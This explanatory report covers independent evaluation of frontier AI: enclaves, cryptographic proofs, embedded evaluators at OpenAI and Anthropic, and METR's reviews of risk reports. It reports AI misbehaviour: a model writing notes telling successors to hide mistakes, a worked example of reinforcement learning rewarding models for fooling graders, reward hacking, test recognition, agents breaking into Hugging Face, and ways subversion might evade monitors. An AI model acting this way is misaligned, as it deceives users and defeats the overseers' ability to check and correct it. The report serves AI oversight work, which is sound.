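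Where there is no enclave, evaluators can use weaker checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests sending the same prompts through an ordinary employee's account over time and looking for changes in the answers. MIRI describes devices that record the traffic into and out of a group of chips. A second group of chips then repeats some of the work to see whether the answers match.

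### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why. For a model test, it would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The evaluator sends the test questions.
3. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced these answers.
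4. The evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The guarantee is mathematical, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. The same method could also verify an analysis of the model's internals, such as a probe's score. But the developer has to see the questions to compute the proof, so the test can't be kept secret from it. The proof also shows only that the calculation was correct. The test may still be poor, and the developer may have committed to a different model from the one it sells.

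The main obstacle is the time proofs take. Schnabl and colleagues describe existing proofs for machine learning as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the calculation (an illustrative figure), UK AISI's test of under five minutes on Kimi K2.5 would take about three days, and longer tests would be impractical.

An evaluator could reduce the work by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. The developer would first commit to all its answers, and the evaluator would then choose which ones the developer must prove. If the developer had falsified 10% of the answers, 30 random checks would miss every false one with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Sampling would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a few altered answers, which may be the dangerous ones.

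### What has run so far

Evaluators have examined the internals of very large models, and they have tested a closed model inside an enclave, but nobody has publicly combined the two. The table lists the most advanced trial of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Most advanced trial | What the evaluator examined | Closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured-access interface | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | Residual stream | No |
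| Supervised room | No published results | – | – |
| Enclave, outputs only | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Answers to private questions | Yes |
| Enclave with access to internals | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Activations | No |
| Enclave that links the test to the public model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Answers | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Not used in any of these trials | – | – |

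Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's small, cheap models, though Google calls it "frontier class". The GLM-5.1 trial is better evidence about whether the method works on large models, but Z.ai publishes that model's weights, so a leak would have exposed nothing secret. A developer that keeps its weights secret has more reason to worry about flaws in the enclave.

### Trust in the chip and its maker

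With an enclave, each side has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the other side. Someone could forge an attestation if the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, and the manufacturer and the cloud company could read the enclave's contents if they colluded. The chip's lowest-level software is usually secret, so outsiders can't check it. Trask and colleagues argue that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one victim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have built confidential computing or announced plans for it. A government evaluator may still refuse to rely on a chip from a rival country.

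Running the same test on two makers' chips lets an evaluator compare the results and believe them while trusting only one of the makers. But it also puts the weights and questions in both enclaves, and a flaw in either can expose them, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Ordinary hardware does the heavy computing, and much simpler devices handle the security-critical work. The system is designed for checking international agreements, so an evaluator would have to adapt it.

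Side channels are another weakness. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but an attacker may learn something from timing, power use or the pattern of messages between chips. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, large clusters give attackers more to observe, because the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal how a model works. Researchers have also found attacks that break enclaves directly. Manufacturers can issue a fix for such an attack, and each side can refuse to use a machine without it. The fix protects later tests but cannot recover weights already stolen.

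Despite these risks, enclaves can still be useful when the developer keeps the machine in its own building. The weights are then no more exposed to outside thieves than usual, and the enclave mainly protects the evaluator's questions. The evaluator faces more risk in this case, because the developer has physical access to the machine.

### Work for the developer

Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, and Trask and colleagues call them the main bottleneck. The 28-minute call in 2024 was an early sign of this. It covered a five-row test of a public model, and a real evaluation involves far more code. The developer also has to adapt its software to run inside an enclave, which Google only partly managed.

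*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but also finds that developers have put less in place than is possible. A shared interface would narrow this gap, even for small developers if the tools were free and a cloud company maintained them.

### Tests that evaluators cannot specify in advance

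An enclave works best when both sides can agree on the code beforehand. Research on a model's internals often can't be planned that far ahead. An evaluator may see a strange pattern, guess at its cause, write a new test and change it several times in a day. If two organisations must approve each version, the evaluator may run out of time.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that agreements let evaluators request further access, so that they can follow up unexpected findings without listing every need at the start. The developer could also approve a set of basic operations in advance, such as reading a layer or training a probe, and let evaluators combine them freely within the exit limit. In the more experimental *Auditor in a box*, an open language model runs inside an enclave and carries out commands that both sides have agreed on, using data that stays private. The project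 has a working demonstration, but a language model can misunderstand a command or be tricked by a malicious one, so the exit would still need its own controls.

For now, evaluators who first develop their code on an open model would need only a few approvals to run it in the enclave. If the results raise a question that they can't answer with the approved code, they could probably answer it faster by working in a supervised room for a few days than by going through another round of code review.

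## Can evaluators work inside the company instead?

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so the weights, training data and logs stay on the developer's machines. If the evaluators use company laptops, they have no copies to lose and cannot expose the data through their own servers, as METR nearly did in May. But the developer has to trust the evaluators themselves, because they will remember what they see and their organisations often test competing models too.

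In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement for six METR staff in October. In November, OpenAI agreed to four pilots on narrower terms.

### What evaluators can learn on site

Remote tests show what a model does when an outsider gives it a task, while the developer's records show how it behaved in training and in its work for the company's own staff.

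Training records matter most when a model does well on a safety test. If a model lets people shut it down in every trial, it may accept shutdown in general, or the developer may have trained it on that test or close copies. John Steidley of the nonprofit Palisade Research argues that only the training data and logs can show which explanation is right (reported in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*). The same records can show when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

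Some behaviour would be hard for outside evaluators to anticipate. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model started writing notes that told later versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would have had to think of this behaviour before designing a test for it.

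Using logs of internal deployment also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. A model fixing an employee's code is doing real work, so its behaviour is better evidence about real use than its behaviour in a staged scenario.

Employees know things that aren't in any log, such as which safety tests their colleagues distrust. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relied partly on interviews with employees.

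### How an evaluator checks a training run

Much of a frontier model's later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) gives the attempt a reward, and training makes behaviour that earns higher rewards more likely. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts like those that scored above their average more likely.

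Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task it cannot solve. In three, it hides the failure, fools the grader and gets a reward of 1. In the other five, it admits the failure and gets 0. The average reward is 0.375. The dishonest attempts score 0.625 above the average and the honest ones 0.375 below it, so training on this task unintentionally teaches the model to hide its failures.

An evaluator who can read a model's attempts during training, its reasoning and the rewards it received can find the cause of a behaviour. The evaluator can also query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the model hides failures in 1% of attempts at an early checkpoint and 15% at a late one, something in the training between them probably caused the rise. Apollo Research reports a related trend from earlier joint work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning went on, models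 could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a paper titled *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*. Such an assessment depends on which records the developer hands over. A training run may include thousands of different tasks, and a developer that chose which ones to share could leave out those that reward dishonesty, even by accident.

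### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, the company first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have drawn their conclusions without those transcripts.

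The three researchers could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A developer that can refuse the next visit therefore has some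 influence over a report even if it requests no changes.

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. It covers the questions a thorough outside inquiry should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. If companies accepted such terms in advance, evaluators would not have to negotiate each visit just after an incident.

### The September pledges

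In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's fuller position that month was more cautious than Altman's phrase. Reuters reports that the company wanted laboratories and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would control their findings, and laboratories could protect sensitive information. Such an agreement could give assessors broad access, but it could also limit them to a narrow project.

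The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed later in September, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not say how to carry it out. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter, asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

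### The talks over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private than in public, according to two people who described the negotiations to Reuters. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

One measure under discussion was for company employees to observe the evaluators as they worked. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this rule applied to individuals, an organisation could comply by assigning separate teams, and METR already limits who knows what about each developer. Applying it to whole organisations would be a serious problem, because so few of them can do this work.

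Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that in current talks it had made clear to previous evaluators that they control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them until the two sides have a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

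Anthropic's distinction has a practical reason, since a new evaluator may misread unfamiliar systems. It also means a newcomer cannot promise the public an independent report. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

The evaluator and the developer can disagree about redactions in good faith, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a fifth of a model's training tasks reward it for hiding failures. The public needs to know this to judge the model, but explaining it might reveal to rivals how the developer builds its training tasks.

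### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees what it calls employee-level access. CNA reports that they have company hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems "broadly comparable" to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish independent assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of its models' architecture.

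These are much better terms than METR had in June, when its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval. They also cover the company's safety practices, so METR can ask whether Anthropic does what it says. But the description comes from Anthropic, and access that is described as wide can still be slow or incomplete in practice. METR's reports will be better evidence of how well the arrangement works.

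### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Each has a different task.

Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will test four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning covert attempts to defeat its own or its successors' alignment or controls.
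- Strong tests designed to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, people would be able to detect the reasoning.

The fourth claim supports the others, because clean transcripts would be much weaker evidence for the second and third claims if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning. UA.News reports that for this work Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints.

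METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can sample checkpoints and read records of training, tests and monitoring. In October, METR had proposed a much wider study of the worst outcomes that a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones reports that METR's researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

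Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI runs on models after training. These include tests for reward hacking, which is gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. This record will be useful to the next evaluator who negotiates with OpenAI.

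Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training to find and correct faults. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less independent checking than the other three.

The table compares announced terms, where they are specific enough. It leaves out Goodfire and METR's November agreement with OpenAI.

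| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the July attack | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November | Transluce at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Duration | 6 days over 3 visits | – | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Systems and records | Transcripts from the incident | Comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents |
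| Staff they may speak to | – | – | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Those OpenAI approves |
| Control over publication | Authors edited the report after OpenAI's comments | METR, without prior approval | Apollo, but it needs a formal statement or its own proof for what staff say | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Customer data, privileged material, some architecture details | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
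| Public objection to redactions | Authors described the redactions and edits | – | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. This restriction undercuts a main reason for embedding. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read the findings, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released.

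### Approved lists and formal statements

Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who doubts a safety test may keep quiet if OpenAI will hear about the conversation. Von Arx also says that none of the assessors can read what employees tell each other on OpenAI's internal Slack.

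Apollo cannot freely publish what it learns from approved staff either. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in logs it can see. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the fact in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo still cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

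The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should check what they say. But it also gives the company a veto over evidence that exists only in people's memories. A refusal would at least be visible, and several refusals in one report would make readers suspicious.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

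### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The November terms do not give evaluators employee-like access. Transluce calls the access under its own agreement "not comparable" to an employee's. This is stronger evidence than outside critics' objections, because Transluce knows the terms and has a reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

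OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and is glad the work is happening, with credible partners and without legal compulsion. He is troubled that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He would consider the pilots a reasonable first step if they lead to wider access.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover more models, give deeper access to OpenAI's tests and include information on how test results influence release decisions. They have not settled the details, but outsiders can check within months whether they followed through.

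Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Such a narrow scope would exclude at least Apollo's question about internal use. EconoTimes is a small outlet and its article includes no reply from OpenAI, so Meinke's complaint deserves some caution until Apollo publishes its first report.

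### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the pilots, all of them closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

Mowshowitz reports that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, but he does not judge whether this justified them. The researchers have instead drawn attention to OpenAI's treatment of evaluators. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the company was having these conversations at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

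These accounts do not establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping evaluators. Mowshowitz warns that the dismissals could still make other employees more careful. Staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information with outsiders may say less in an interview, even one the company has approved. This is one reason evaluators ask for protection from retaliation, and that protection would need to cover the employees they interview.

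### Using the right to object

A right to object publicly to redactions is only useful if evaluators exercise it, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows why they might not. METR designed the pilot behind the report to include a summary statement about redactions, which it would mark as "qualified" if the removals mattered enough. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but these removals did not lead METR to qualify its statement or mention them elsewhere in the text. A reader who saw an unqualified statement could not conclude that nothing of interest was missing.

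METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected the project. It challenged only redactions it considered fairly serious, and it sometimes held back unflattering claims. It also offered companies a "silent exit", presumably a chance to withdraw without a public announcement.

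Readers could judge redactions better if evaluators always published how many there were, the category of each and its effect on the conclusions. A routine count would not look like an accusation, so evaluators would risk less by including it. As a further safeguard, evaluators can also send the full report to an independent reader, as Transluce will do, though its reader sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

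### Can a few people cover a large company?

Six evaluators have about 500 working days between them in four months. Suppose a training run leaves 10 million transcripts, and one in 100,000 shows serious misbehaviour, or 100 in all. If each evaluator reads 100 random transcripts a day, the team reads 50,000, or 0.5% of the total. It then has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one of the 100.

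The team therefore needs software to choose what to read. If a filter catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, the evaluators have about 10,000 to read, which takes a fifth of their time. If it wrongly flags one in 50, they have 200,000, four times as many as they can read. A filter also tends to find the kinds of misbehaviour its designers had in mind. Greenblatt's complaints about AI agents suggest that having another model read the transcripts does not yet solve the problem.

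Investigating incidents also takes time. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Three people spent up to 18 working days between them on site investigating that attack. At the same rate, all 80 would take up to 1,440 working days, nearly three times what Apollo's whole team has. Most of the alleged incidents were probably smaller, but someone would have to examine them to confirm that.

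Small teams do better with a narrow question. METR and Redwood staff found new vulnerabilities in short exercises testing the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. A team of six can examine one training run, one set of tests or one serious incident in depth. It cannot vouch for a company with thousands of employees, and a favourable report on one project is little evidence about the others.

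Evaluators inside an AI company are comparable to the government examiners who work full-time inside the largest US banks, reading internal records and questioning staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, a team roughly ten times the size of METR's at Anthropic.

Embedded AI evaluators also have much less legal power than bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiners, limit them to agreed topics or end their visit, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. Embedded AI evaluators are there because the company invited them, and they can only advise and publish. Being able to publish is an advantage, though, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential and the public rarely learns what they found.

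Even 65 examiners with legal powers missed a great deal at JPMorgan, which lost about $6 billion in 2012 on the "London Whale" trades. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the portfolio out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not pursued the omission. METR and Redwood, with three people and no legal powers, faced a similar gap at OpenAI. They noticed that transcripts were missing, but got a more complete set only because OpenAI let them come back.

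## Can outsiders check the developer's own tests instead of running new ones?

Outsiders can also review tests the developer has already run. Reviewers read the developer's write-up and judge whether the method was sound, the evidence is complete and the conclusion follows. A few people can do this in weeks without access to the model, so review suits models that are too sensitive to share and experiments that no outside group has the equipment to repeat.

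Most reviews so far have examined a risk report, which is a developer's own written argument, with evidence, about the risks of its models. Anthropic's February 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months but is vaguer about outside review. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking it. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

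### One review from start to finish

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that argument.

Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could not show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The company reasoned that a model that could not replace such a researcher could not automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk was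 low in every field.

METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement. The supplement contained the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked during an earlier review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May, nine weeks after it started.

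METR judged the main claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information is whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and included everything it could easily have shared. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement is METR's own view of the claim, based on evidence from any source. The table shows four of the five claims METR rated.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
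|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | – | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | – | Agree |

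A "significant" issue creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. METR found no "critical" issues, meaning ones that would have made it disagree with that conclusion.

The survey had several faults. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. The opening line said that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

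Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify but did not question the people whose answers implied low risk, so the follow-up could lower the result but not raise it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

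METR also objected to the logic. Ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research enormously by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results, for example, while people chose the direction. METR thought AI research was probably an early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue the point explicitly.

### What Anthropic corrected and what stayed private

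Anthropic's report stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR called this a miscount because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question, which slightly overstated the result.

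METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one of the report with the expected changes. It advises readers to use the original review. If METR had published only the updated one, readers would have seen a corrected report and a milder review, and would not have known what problems METR had found.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Much of the evidence still remained private, including the company's internal research tests and its monitoring for acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material from the public.

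METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report had not shown this. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own testing of Opus 4.6 and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. This limits how far review can replace testing, because METR would have had neither kind of evidence if the developer had kept the model in-house and no outsider had tested it.

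### How the reviews developed

The practice began with a trial in 2025, when Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might take harmful actions on their own, to prepare for duties it might later have under its policy. It published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took just over two months and changed the report considerably. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR's main reservation was that Anthropic may have trusted its alignment tests too much, because a model could learn to recognise a test without writing any reasoning about it.

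Anthropic also asked METR to judge the company's redactions to the public report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed text affected METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and METR found them justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

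In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and again produced two versions. The table compares four of the five reviews.

| Published | Subject | Main material METR had | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | Checked it under a non-disclosure agreement; changed nothing |
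| May 2026 | Automated R&D, February report | Supplement with survey details; answers from an earlier review | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated R&D, August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

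The October reviewers had less access than METR had for the pilot a year earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked from the internal report alone. They had taken on the work before Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, and they expected different terms in future.

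METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more work because it was part of a wider study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that the models had not crossed it.

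In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all its internal AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. So people who disagree about the threshold also disagree about how soon those protections are due.

In May, METR could show that a survey was weak evidence but had little internal data to replace it. In November it had that data and could make its own estimate. Reviewers can criticise an argument using only documents, but they usually need the underlying data to reach a different answer.

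### Advice before the experiments are finished

A reviewer who first sees the experiments after they have been run may be too late to improve them. If METR had seen the Opus 4.6 survey before Anthropic sent it out, someone could have added a "less than 1%" option in a minute. Once the answers were in, Anthropic could fix the omission only by running the survey again.

OpenAI consulted METR and other outside reviewers earlier, while it could still change its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, according to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. The company acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. In October 2025, METR published details of its own recommendations and what OpenAI did about them.

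Agreeing on a method in advance also makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. For the same reason, medical researchers register a trial's design before they have the data. But a reviewer who helped design an experiment will partly be judging their own work. A developer could avoid this by asking one group for advice and another for the final review.

### Specialist reviewers for separate chapters

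METR did not review the sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, because it lacks the expertise. SecureBio has taken on that subject. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report and, in October, was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of its August report.

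SecureBio works under much tighter terms than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the company can block publication, because readers cannot know whether it would have allowed an unfavourable one.

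Dividing a report among specialists also leaves gaps between the chapters. For example, Anthropic claims that AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields. Checking this would require comparing AI's progress in machine learning with its progress in fields such as biology. METR said it had not investigated the claim deeply because it lacked the expertise, and a reviewer who covered only the biology chapter would have no reason to make that comparison. A lead reviewer responsible for the whole argument could assign someone to check such claims.

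### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

In November 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, assessing the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

The pilot combined review with testing. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR did not need their approval for the text of the public report.

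This arrangement has two advantages over reviewing one model before its release. It covers models the public may never get, and METR can repeat it on a schedule that product launches don't disrupt. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. The public report names the four that took part, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and withdrew. METR offered this option because it depends on good relations with the companies, which also made it cautious about redactions and unflattering claims. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers cannot learn from the report which of the four monitors its agents worst.

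METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Naming the participants at the start would make any withdrawal visible, but some companies might then decline to join. METR may therefore have had to choose between a stricter exercise and one with four participants.

### How much assurance does a review give?

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how confident an auditor can be. The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues (AL1 to AL3) instead describe what a developer hands over.

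An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and roughly matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, look at the company as a whole and rely less on its own statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which still need research, are meant to withstand deliberate deception by the company, and verification at AAL-4 is continuous. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

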